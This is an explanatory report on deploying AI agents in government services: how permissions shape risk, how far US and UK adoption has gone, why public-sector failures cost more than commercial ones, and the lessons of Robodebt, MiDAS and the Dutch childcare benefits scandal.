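# AI agents in government and regulated public services: what failures cost and how fast to deploy

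## What is an AI agent, and where do public bodies use them?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through software tools, with little or no step-by-step human direction. Public bodies in the United States and Britain have started using agents, or planning to, mostly for office work such as sorting enquiries and verifying entitlements. Computers already handled much of this work, but an agent can change someone's record or payment without a member of staff taking the last step. If that step is wrong, a benefit may stop or an essential service may stall, and the person affected usually cannot switch to another provider. How thoroughly a public body should test an agent, and how fast it should extend the agent's use, therefore depend heavily on the harm a failure would cause.

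These questions come up in four settings: civilian agencies, which pay benefits, collect taxes and issue permits; defence; public health care, including state-run hospitals such as those of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA); and utilities and emergency services. Utilities and emergency services are often private companies or local bodies, but they work under public regulation, and households cannot choose another water main, just as they cannot choose another tax office.

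### The parts of an agent

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of Congress, acknowledged in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) on AI agents that the term has no single agreed definition. In GAO's example, a customer service chatbot can answer a question about the status of an order, while an agent could work with other software to process a return.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent more exactly. Its core is a model, usually a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), which interprets the situation and selects the next step. The agent acts through tools, which are software such as a records database or an email account. It also draws on outside data and keeps a memory of what it has found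 and done, which helps it plan over many steps. Its permissions determine what it may read and change.

The permissions deserve most of a public body's attention, because they limit the harm that the other parts can do. If two offices buy the same model, but one lets it only read a benefits database while the other also lets it write to the database, only the second office has an agent that can stop a payment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. An administrator can give a bot too much power unintentionally by granting more access than it needs.

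### One change of address, handled three ways

Suppose a woman who receives housing benefit moves to a new flat and has to tell the benefits office.

In the first version, the office uses an automated decision system, which is any software, even a set of simple fixed rules, that makes or largely determines an official decision. She fills in an online form. The program checks that the postcode exists, writes the new address to her record and, if the postcode falls in a different rent area, recalculates her payment from a table. No member of staff looks at the case, but officials and programmers have already written all the rules that determine what the program can do, and the same form with the same record always produces the same result.

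Hand-coded rules can still be bad. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that refuses benefits to anyone who has been unemployed for more than six months without a break. The rule looks neutral but may exclude women who took maternity leave. Hand-coded systems like this one are the first of the paper's five classes, followed by glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic systems. The typology separates two classes only where a technical difference changes what people can do, for example whether a citizen can contest a decision or an auditor can inspect its logic.

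In the second version, the office uses an assistant, an AI system that answers or drafts while a person takes every action. The woman sends an email in her own words. The assistant extracts her new address, drafts the change to her record and a reply, and perhaps flags that her rent may have changed. A caseworker reads the draft and presses save. The assistant cannot change the record itself, but the record will still be wrong if the assistant misreads the flat number and the caseworker misses the mistake.

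In the third version, an agent has the goal of dealing with incoming changes of circumstances. It reads the email, searches for her record, finds two people with the same name, and compares other details to pick one. It writes the new address, finds that the move takes her into another rent area, opens a reassessment of her housing costs, suspends the payment until she sends the new tenancy agreement, and mails her a letter. The agent put this sequence together itself, without a rule written by an official that led from the email to the suspension, and a differently worded email might have led to another sequence. It could suspend the payment only because someone had granted it that access, perhaps months earlier and with other cases in mind. The power to act lies partly in the model's choice of steps and partly in its permissions, and no person decides to stop the payment when it happens.

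A system can also move from one category to another without anyone replacing it. If an office removes an agent's write access, the same model becomes an assistant again. The opposite change is just as easy, and people are less likely to notice it. A tool that staff have used for a year to draft letters becomes an agent when an administrator connects it to outgoing mail and lets it send them.

### Risk profiles and deployment pacing

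The risk profile of a use lists the failures it can produce and estimates how likely and severe each one is, how many people it would affect, how long it would go unnoticed and how reversible it is. Reversibility means how fully and quickly someone can undo an action's effects, and at whose cost.

Some invented figures show how much the later elements matter. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 address changes a week and attaches one in 200 to the wrong person's record, making ten errors a week. Each error affects two people, because one record stays out of date and another gets a false address. If the office finds every error on the next working day, it has about two to correct at any time. At the same error rate, if it learns of them only after six weeks, when letters come back or tenants complain, it has 60 errors to correct and 120 people affected.

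Mistakes within this one task vary just as widely in severity and reversibility. Correcting an address takes a minute. Paying back a suspended benefit takes longer, and it does not restore the tenancy if the landlord has already evicted the claimant. If a letter with medical details has gone to a stranger, the disclosure cannot be undone.

Deployment pacing is the speed at which a public body widens three things: the number of users, the agent's access to data and systems, and its independence from human approval. A public body can widen one without widening the others. An office could use the agent for every address change in the country while a caseworker approves each one, or let it act alone for a single town. FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026) reports that VA GPT, the US Department of Veterans Affairs' internal tool for generating text, has more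 than 95,000 users, who report saving two to three hours a week. Letting the same tool amend veterans' claims would be a different kind of expansion from adding users, and would carry different risks.

### How far adoption has gone in 2026

The fullest official record is the US federal AI use case inventory, to which agencies report each year under rules from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, found 710 entries for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025, a rise of 69% from 2024 to 2025. Some outlets reported that federal use had more than doubled, because they used a lower figure for 2024. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives that figure as 1,757, which makes the rise 105%.

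Part of the growth comes from a change in what NASA counts. Its entries rose by 407, from 18 to 425, which is more than a quarter of the federal increase. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports a NASA spokeswoman's explanation that the agency had begun to include research and development uses, without any major change in what it does with AI.

Not every entry is a working system. Global Government Forum counts 1,818 uses as deployed or piloted, about half the total. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that, among uses with a known stage, nearly 60% were still in pilot or in preparation. It also counted 445 "high-impact" uses, the federal label for AI that significantly affects people's rights or safety. At the Social Security Administration, 17 entries, just over half of its list, support service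 delivery and benefits processing.

The inventory is also incomplete. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and most basic research, so there is no comparable public figure for defence. Private utilities and local emergency services do not report to it. A yearly list also goes out of date quickly. The FBI disclosed 50 uses in January 2026, but later that year its chief AI officer spoke of 139 approved uses, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026).

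It is harder to tell how many of the 3,611 entries are agents. The 2025 form was the first to offer "agentic AI" as an option for the type of technology, but each agency decides what the term covers. The form also dropped a 2024 question on whether the AI could act without direct human involvement, so the 2025 file does not show which systems can. In 2024, the answer was no for more than 60% of entries, according to Das and colleagues. Some agents may not have their own entry, because OMB lets agencies report 20 common commercial uses collectively. These include booking travel accommodation, managing help desk tickets and implementing security controls, tasks in which software might act as well as advise.

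Official figures for Britain are more limited. The government's projects include GOV.UK Chat and an agent for jobseekers, and its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central departments to publish a record of the algorithmic tools they use. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a study of AI use in organisations, counted 141 such records in August 2026, too few for statistics. The study also shows a problem with the word "agentic". It classifies the US inventory by technology but leaves out the entries marked "agentic" because they do not correspond to a single type.

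Estimates of agent use come mostly from surveys. The most quoted is a March 2026 poll of more than 200 US government technology executives, which Market Connections ran for ServiceNow, a company that sells agent software. *Agencies eye agentic AI but readiness questions linger*, published by Government Executive, whose parent company owns Market Connections, reports that 53% said their agencies were exploring agentic AI or planning pilots, and 15% said they were implementing it or had finished doing so. These are percentages of executives, several of whom may work for the same agency, and "exploring" could mean only that an agency has met with a supplier. The 15% figure is more informative, though it depends on what each respondent counts as an agent.

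Chatbots are much more widely deployed than agents. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the large agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025, according to FedScoop. These chatbots are assistants under the definitions above, unless an agency has connected them to systems that they can change. Some of the gains that officials credit to AI have little to do with agents. The VA's average claims processing time fell from 141 days to 81, and FedTech attributes part of that fall to Automated Decision Support, a system it does not describe as an agent.

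The practical test for a product with "agent" in its name is what it can change before a person approves. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) describes three current federal uses, and they come out differently:

- The Food and Drug Administration uses agentic AI to help staff with tasks from meeting management to the review of products before they reach the market. As long as reviewers take every action themselves, most of this is an assistant's work.
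- The VA has agents in its virtual contact centre that help collect patient information. Under a contract worth up to $1.6 billion, the supplier, Salesforce, says its agents will route triage cases and verify benefits, which are actions, and will also feed information to staff during live calls, which is assistance.
- The Internal Revenue Service uses Salesforce agents to process requests in its Office of Chief Counsel, its appeals office and its taxpayer advocate service. A Salesforce executive says they will not pay out funds or make final decisions. That is a supplier's assurance, and it leaves room for steps short of a final decision, such as where a request goes and how long it waits.

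On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the creation of America.gov, a single conversational entry point to federal services. It would answer questions in plain language and, where the law and the technology allow, complete transactions for people who sign in, according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026). The order applies to services with more than 100,000 users a year. The portal would be an assistant if it only answered questions, but it would need write access to agency records to file a change of address. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including two US agencies, advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks for now.

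Cost may slow the adoption of agents, whatever officials decide about risk. ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire* reports that many agencies have used AI on trial terms or at introductory prices, and that GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, expects federal use to slow over the following eight to ten months as those deals expire. Suppliers often charge by how much data a model processes, so the bill grows with every case an agent handles.

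## How do the consequences of failure differ from commercial use?

A retailer's agent and a benefits office's agent can make the same mistake, such as matching a document to the wrong person, with very different results, partly because of the powers public bodies hold and partly because of the position of the people they serve. Most of the well-documented failures in public bodies involve fixed rules or data matching, because public bodies have used these simpler systems for much longer than agents. Those failures are still a fair guide, because the harm came from what the office could do to people, and an agent with the same permissions could do it too.

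### Where public power changes the result

A benefits office can stop paying someone before it investigates, whereas a company that believes a customer owes it money usually has to ask for it and, if the customer refuses, go to court. In 2025, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), used Home Office travel data to look for Child Benefit claimants who had moved abroad. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries, suspended payments at once and wrote to the families for proof that they lived in the UK. The report estimates that 38% of the cases proved ineligible, while 59% were eligible or were dropped because payroll records showed work in the UK. If those shares hold for every enquiry, HMRC suspended payments to about 14,000 families without establishing any grounds for it. In an earlier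 pilot, staff had checked payroll records before contacting anyone, which removed 12% of matches. HMRC left out this check in the rollout because it had to use temporary staff and thought the check was too complicated for them.

None of these families could take their claim elsewhere, since only HMRC pays Child Benefit. An unhappy airline passenger can book the next flight with a competitor, but an Australian job seeker whose payment the government cancels has to wait four weeks and then apply again to the same agency. The public body has less choice too. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) lists universal service among the constraints on government: a system has to serve all citizens equitably, even where a narrower service would make commercial sense. A firm whose agent handles unusual cases badly can stop selling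 to those customers, but a benefits office still has to serve them.

A public body can also get the facts right and still act unlawfully, because officials need legal authority for what they do. Australian law once required officials to cancel or reduce the payment of a job seeker who persistently missed compulsory tasks without a reasonable excuse. In April 2022 Parliament changed "must" to "may" in that provision, so an official now had to consider whether cancellation suited the person's circumstances. But nobody changed the software, which kept cancelling payments automatically once an official had recorded the failure. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 964 people lost their payments unlawfully in this way before the department paused these cancellations in July 2024. Officials might have cancelled some of the payments anyway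 if they had weighed each case, but the cancellations were still unlawful.

Another Australian case shows even more clearly that accuracy and legality are different things. For decades the benefits agency used a method called income apportionment when a payslip did not show which days someone had worked. If a café worker earned 700 dollars over two weeks, the agency assumed 50 dollars a day and split the total between two benefit periods on that basis. The law required it to count income in the period in which the person earned it. Australia's Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee, examining a bill on the problem in 2025, reported official estimates that the method might affect 5.5 million debts. The method was often inconsistent with the law, even though in 35% to 40% of sampled cases the person would have owed slightly more without it.

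Unlike a company, a government can escape such trouble by having the law changed retrospectively. The Australian Parliament made the debts valid in this way, and the Department of Social Services' *Validation of the historical use of income apportionment* now describes them as "valid and enforceable". People can still pursue certain legal claims unless they accept a payment under the government's resolution scheme. The payment is up to 600 Australian dollars for each eligible debt, according to Lye (2026) in *Public statement income apportionment following High Court decision*.

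The same case shows how many people one faulty method can affect. The Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* gives an estimate of 2.9 million people and 4.3 billion Australian dollars in debts over more than 30 years. A caseworker who misreads a rule gets only her own files wrong, but the same error built into a national system affects every case that meets the rule's conditions. In most markets, competition limits the damage, because one bank's miscalculation does not affect other banks' customers. That protection weakens if the banks all buy the same agent.

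People on low incomes depend most on public payments, and they often have the least time, money or confidence to dispute a decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that First Nations people make up 16% of those using the employment service but 46% of those whose payments the system unlawfully cancelled. Nearly a quarter of the people affected had a recorded vulnerability such as homelessness, mental illness or poor literacy. Disputing a decision can be hard work for anyone. HMRC sent families who had travelled within the European Economic Area a 14-page letter with more than 70 standard questions. One Belfast mother had to find three months of bank statements, school letters and hospital records, according to The Detail's *Around 90% of NI parents were wrongly targeted*.

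This makes a lack of complaints difficult to interpret. HMRC told the auditors that complaints and compensation had remained low, with 3,200 pounds paid in total to 51 claimants by April 2026. Perhaps few families suffered a loss, or few went to the trouble of proving one. A retailer would also have seen its sales fall, but HMRC had no such figure to watch. Its performance measures concentrated on compliance, so it could not say how long it took on average to restore a payment. It did get other warnings, including press coverage and more than 22,500 calls, and it changed the process within two to four weeks of the first problems. The unlawful Australian cancellations, at fewer than ten a week, went on for more than two years, and the agencies' own quality checks missed them. Infrequent errors may therefore be more dangerous in one respect than a sudden large number of them, because too few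 people call to alert the agency.

Compensation can be harder to get from a government too. People can sue the US federal government for injuries only where Congress has allowed it, and the law that allows it has exceptions. One protects official decisions that involve "an element of judgment or choice". The Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025) describes the case of a family whose house the FBI raided by mistake in 2017. Lower courts dismissed their claims, partly because the officers had used discretion in preparing the raid. In June 2025 the Supreme Court revived the suit but left the appeals court to decide whether the exception applied. An agency might try the same defence for its choice of how closely to supervise an AI agent. Companies have had less success with similar defences. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot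 was responsible for its own statements, a case cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026).

A court can cancel an unlawful government decision for everyone it affects, a remedy that customers of a business generally lack. In April 2025 the US government ended more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over 100 million dollars. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the officials who chose which grants to end had no statutory authority to do so, and that the terminations violated the Constitution. Staff had used ChatGPT to help produce reasons for ending grants and had not examined the applications, according to CBS News' *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"*. McMahon compared blaming ChatGPT to the excuse that the devil made someone do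 it, according to the Free Speech Center's article of the same title as the case (2026). The ruling came quickly, a year after the plaintiffs sued, but they included three national scholarly associations, and a single benefit claimant would have found it harder to get one. In England and Wales, the Law Commission has said that judicial review, the procedure for challenging the lawfulness of public decisions, is "not well-suited" to automated ones, according to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*.

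### Three kinds of stake

A failure can break a legal duty, interrupt an essential operation or put people in physical danger. These harms affect different people and develop at different speeds, so a public body that groups them all as "high risk" will probably prepare for the wrong one.

**A breach of a legal or regulatory duty** usually hurts the person named in the decision first, though some breaches, such as a missing record of reasons, may hurt nobody until someone tries to appeal. The effect can be immediate. The Australian system cancelled payments as soon as an official recorded a failure, and the person lost four weeks' income. Most of these people had little to fall back on, since the usual payment was about 715 to 837 Australian dollars a fortnight and the estimated poverty line for a single adult was 978.

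Lost money is the easiest harm to put right, and even that takes time. By 1 December 2025, 17 months after the department had paused the cancellations, it had repaid 604 of the 964 people, at an average of about 1,445 Australian dollars each. The Commonwealth Ombudsman judged the scheme unfair because anyone claiming further losses had to find old records to prove the effects of the government's own error. In the humanities case, the writer Elizabeth Kadetsky said that her 60,000-dollar grant had required her to take a year's leave from her job. The grant period should have ended on 30 April 2026. The ruling in her favour came a week later, when a court could still order the government to honour the grant but the year she had set aside for the book was over.

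**Interrupting an essential operation** harms even people whose cases the agent never handled. If an agent that sorts emergency calls stops working, everyone who calls that evening may wait longer, and the harm can begin within minutes. A failed benefit payment run takes days to hurt people, mostly through missed rent and too little food. Engineers can restart either system, but that doesn't undo the harm to a patient whose ambulance came too late. When an online shop goes down, most of its customers buy elsewhere or wait until the next day.

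Evidence on this kind of failure is thinner. Salahuddin and colleagues separate it from failures of accountability and compliance, and argue that each makes the others worse. For instance, if nobody knows which unit is responsible for a tool, nobody starts the recovery procedure. Their model of security failures is conceptual and built from existing literature, and it does not measure how often public services stop or for how long.

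A legal failure can also force an operation to stop. HMRC opened no new enquiries between the end of October 2025 and March 2026, and restarted with a limit of 50 a week. It estimates that the first rollout saved 60 million pounds, compared with the 128 million it had assumed for the year. An essential service such as water supply cannot pause for months the way fraud checks can, so the agency running it needs another way to do the work before it relies on an agent. That may become harder. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, observes that the US government is cutting its expert workforce just as it adopts AI. If the people who used to do a job have left, switching off a faulty agent also interrupts the service.

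**Physical danger to the public.** The people hurt may have had no dealings with the agency. In the mistaken FBI raid, officers followed a satellite navigation device to the wrong house in suburban Atlanta. They broke down the door, set off a stun grenade, handcuffed one person and held family members at gunpoint before one of the officers noticed the address on some mail. This kind of harm happens within seconds or minutes, and the only remedy afterwards is money.

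The raid did not involve an AI agent. The officers at the door could have checked the address themselves, but none of them caught the wrong location data. In the change-of-address example, an agent that writes a false address to a benefits record causes a lost letter or a suspended payment. The same error in a warrant file could send armed officers to a stranger's home. The danger of editing a record therefore depends on who uses it next, which the office that installs the agent may not know.

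### The same error rate in two offices

An example shows how much these differences can matter. Suppose two agents each handle 1,000,000 cases a year and get 0.5% of them wrong, or 5,000 errors each. One works for a retailer and mistakenly sends $40 refunds to the wrong customers. The other works for a benefits office and mistakenly stops payments of $1,500 a month to people who are entitled to them.

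| | Retailer | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Errors a year | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Amount per error | 40 dollars | 1,500 dollars a month |
| Time to correct | one week | six months |
| Total misdirected or withheld | 200,000 dollars | 45,000,000 dollars |

On these figures, the benefits office's errors cost 225 times as much, though both agents would score 99.5% on an accuracy test. Even that ratio leaves out how long people go without the money. Multiplying each dollar by the number of weeks its owner lacks it raises the ratio to nearly 3,000. The total is also right only if everyone appeals and wins, because someone who never appeals keeps losing $1,500 a month after the six months.

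The office could reduce the damage by making the agent more accurate, but to bring the sum withheld down to the retailer's 200,000 dollars, the agent could make only about 22 such mistakes in a million cases. Correcting mistakes faster would be an easier way to reduce the damage. If the office restored each payment within a week, the sum withheld would fall to about 1.7 million dollars at the same error rate. The office could instead keep paying until someone had settled the case, and accept that it would sometimes overpay. HMRC moved in this direction in its second rollout, when it gave families a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended payments.

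Now suppose that all 5,000 errors fall on one group, which accounts for 50,000 of the million cases. The overall error rate is still 0.5% and the total withheld is still 45 million dollars, so a manager who watches only the overall figures will see no change. But one in ten of the group's cases now goes wrong. If the group's members live near one another, the relatives and neighbours who might have lent them money may be short of it too. The office may also have broken equality law, which it might not have done if the errors had fallen at random.

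Real errors often cluster like this because they share a cause. Someone who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin crossed a land border with no passport checks, so the Home Office had no record of the return. In HMRC's pilot, the data flagged 129 families in Northern Ireland as having left the country, but only 28 had, according to The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate*. Across the whole pilot, 46% of the matches HMRC investigated proved eligible or dropped out at the payroll check. Clustering also means that a single change can remove many errors at once. For the second rollout, HMRC excluded Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland. It could have done this before the first rollout if it had looked at the pilot's results by region and acted on them.

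### Should the sector or the action set the level of caution?

The difference between public and commercial use is easy to overstate, because commercial failures can also be serious and hard to reverse. A bank's agent that wrongly freezes an account can leave a customer unable to pay the rent, and she cannot move the frozen money to a competitor. An airline's maintenance agent that marks a faulty part as repaired endangers more people than almost any error in a tax letter. A drug overdose is no easier to reverse in a private hospital than in a public one.

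Much government work, however, is routine. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) describes public-sector tasks as well documented, consistent and repetitive, which makes them well suited to automation. Agencies classified only about 12% of the AI uses in the US federal inventory as high-impact. They may underreport, since they apply the label themselves and it brings extra duties, but the true share would have to be several times higher for most federal AI uses to be high-impact.

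The refund and benefit example gives a further reason to look at the action, because the difference between the two cases comes entirely from the size of the payment and the time it takes to restore it. If a private insurer wrongly stops 5,000 disability payments of 1,500 dollars a month and takes six months to settle the disputes, it also withholds 45 million dollars. If a tax office misdirects 5,000 refunds of 40 dollars and corrects them within a week, the amount at stake is 200,000 dollars, the same as for the retailer.

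There is still a good argument for treating government separately. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) accepts that public and private organisations often perform comparable tasks, but points out that public ones must meet exceptionally strict requirements for fair process and documentation. Caputo explains that these exist because courts, legislators and the public need to understand why an agency made a decision and who was responsible for it. A shop probably doesn't need its agent to record why it corrected an address, but a benefits office may need that record two years later, when someone asks why a payment stopped.

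Judging by the action alone also makes it easy to define the action too narrowly. Writing a one-line summary of a grant is clerical work, and a chatbot that does it would look harmless in an inventory. In the humanities case, officials used such summaries to help justify ending people's funding.

It is better to set the level of caution by the action, and to treat the sector's legal duties as a minimum that applies even when little is at stake. For a tool that books meeting rooms, that minimum might be a simple log. A single level of caution for the whole sector would put too many safeguards on that tool or too few on a benefits decision. For an agent, the level should depend on the most harmful step its permissions allow, because nobody knows in advance which steps it will take. The address-change agent may spend nearly all its time updating postcodes, but if it can suspend a payment, the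 office should test and supervise it as a system that suspends payments.

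## What did earlier automated government decisions do when they failed?

In the 2010s three governments used software to help decide who had received too much public money, and all three spent years compensating people. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised false welfare debts, Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly accused unemployed people of fraud, and the Dutch tax authority wrongly demanded childcare benefit back from tens of thousands of parents. None of these cases involved an AI agent. Robodebt and MiDAS followed fixed rules, and in the Netherlands officials did much of the damage themselves. The three cases are still the best-documented evidence of the harm that fast automation of official decisions can do, because courts, auditors and inquiries later obtained many of the internal records.

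### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, under the Robodebt scheme, Australia's Department of Human Services compared people's tax records with the income they had reported while on benefit. Benefit depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax data gave a total for a longer period, sometimes a whole year. The software divided that total evenly among the fortnights and treated any excess over the reported income as a possible overpayment. The person then had to explain the difference, or the department recorded a debt, which it could take from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. This account comes from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved the final compensation. Robodebt could spread a year's pay over 26 benefit periods, whereas income apportionment had split one payslip between two.

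For example, a student might receive benefit from July to December while earning nothing, then graduate and earn 2,000 dollars a fortnight from January to June. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, so her tax record shows only her total income for the year, 26,000 dollars. This example simplifies the real rules by assuming that the full benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above 150 dollars.

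| | Actual | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit | 0 dollars | 1,000 dollars |
| Benefit due each fortnight | 600 dollars | 175 dollars |
| Benefit paid each fortnight | 600 dollars | 600 dollars |
| Apparent debt | 0 dollars | 5,525 dollars |

She reported her income correctly every fortnight and owes nothing, but she has to prove it, perhaps years later and with payslips from an employer she has left. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same amount all year. An expert who advised the official inquiry pointed out in The Conversation that many people on benefits have uneven incomes, particularly students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

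The government unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people, and collected about 751 million of it. Every debt based only on averaging was unlawful, even if the amount happened to be right, so an error rate would not mean much here.

Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not comply with the law. In February 2015 two ministers were briefed that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that left out the warning and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. Once the scheme was running, a tribunal rejected averaging in many individual cases. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the inquiry that reported in 2023, describes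 heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. It concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at the start of 2017, but the scheme continued for almost three more years.

In 2020 the government reduced the averaged debts to zero, and in 2021 it settled a class action for 112 million dollars. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants had never seen. The documents supported a more serious allegation, that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to 548.5 million dollars more, and Beach approved the deal in June 2026. Claimants will share 475 million of this, and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. Most eligible claimants can take a fixed payment of 1,000 or 1,750 dollars, or ask for an individual assessment. Close relatives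 of people who died can also claim, if the debt materially contributed to the death and they developed a psychiatric illness as a result.

The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than 2.4 billion dollars. That is almost exactly the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so it probably includes about a billion dollars that the government claimed but never collected. A stricter count would start with the 751 million that the government collected and then had to repay, in whole or in large part. On that basis, Robodebt brought in little or nothing, and the settlements cost up to 660 million on top of its running costs.

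### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. One of its errors was nearly the same as Robodebt's. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and if an employer did not break them down by week, the software divided the total by 13. A worker who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight, would appear to have earned $500 in each of those eight weeks.

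MiDAS went further than Robodebt by treating an unexplained difference as deliberate fraud. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, the system sent the person a questionnaire and recorded intentional fraud if they didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 by post. It also recorded fraud if they ticked "I needed the money" when asked why they had believed they were entitled to benefits, even if they had denied giving false information. If the overpayment was 500 dollars or more, the person had to repay it and pay a penalty of four times the amount.

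Many people never knew the agency had asked them anything. MiDAS reviewed six years of claims, so it posted questionnaires to the online accounts of people who had stopped claiming long before. The emails telling them to check their accounts did not mention fraud. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, was told to pay $7,095 plus a $28,380 penalty. A staff member had opened her file, and somebody had logged in to her account 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding, so hers is not a clear case of a computer acting alone.

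The best-known figure for MiDAS, that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, comes from a first review of some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The final figures are lower. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the state reviewed 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that also went to an investigator, for a total of about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the cases.

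In most reversals, the agency decided that the person still owed money for an overpayment but had not meant to cheat. The 85% is therefore an error rate for fraud accusations, and a smaller share of people had received the right amount all along. Partway through the review of the cases that involved staff, 72% of the reversals were in cases where the agency had averaged wages over the quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes a different fault, in importing data, that often led the system to accuse people based on incomplete records.

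It is hard to establish how much MiDAS did without staff. The final review attributes 64% of the cases to the computer, but the agency had earlier estimated that about 14.8% of its findings might have been fully automatic. The difference may depend on what counts as human involvement. Staff could move a case to the next stage with a click, and those who decided cases themselves used the same if-then rules as the software, so a staff member's name in a file did not show that anyone had considered whether the claimant meant to deceive.

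Michigan's auditor general found that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings appealed to them, and that the backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). Claimants sued that month. The agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases in August, after 22 months, which is less than half as long as Robodebt lasted.

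Getting the money back took much longer. In 2017 the state said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. It agreed to a separate $20 million settlement in 2022, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Only a little over 3,000 people were due a share, according to WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud*. Four claimants also sued two of the agency's supervisors personally, but lost on appeal. The court held that no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful, because these claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, FindLaw).

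### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare and could later demand it back. It helped choose which claims to check with a risk-scoring model whose inputs included non-Dutch nationality. The scandal often comes up in discussions of AI because of this model, but the scoring explains only who came under suspicion, and parents were ruined by what officials did next.

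The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament from the junior minister in charge of compensation, lists the official signs that the authority treated a parent with bias. They include stopping the benefit without looking at the individual case, asking for far too many documents, failing to ask again when something was missing, running a "zero tolerance" investigation, and refusing or cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity. Some parents lost the benefit because they had supposedly not answered letters that the authority could not always show it had sent.

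Nobody has measured an error rate for the original decisions. About 69,000 people applied for compensation, and by the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the lower house of parliament. That number is disputed. A quick first check had turned away 14,805 parents whom a full assessment later recognised as victims. The newspaper NRC, however, reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. The minister rejected this because postal records can prove that a letter was sent but not how the parent responded, and she refused to reopen settled cases.

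One demand for repayment could lead to others, because the authority deducted childcare debts from parents' other benefits. It reclaimed or withheld more than 200,000 euros from one family over eight benefit years, some of it rightly, and seized part of the mother's wages, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for the harm to her children as well. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) have since raised the ruling in parliament in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. The court considered the family exceptional, so other children will have to prove their own cases.

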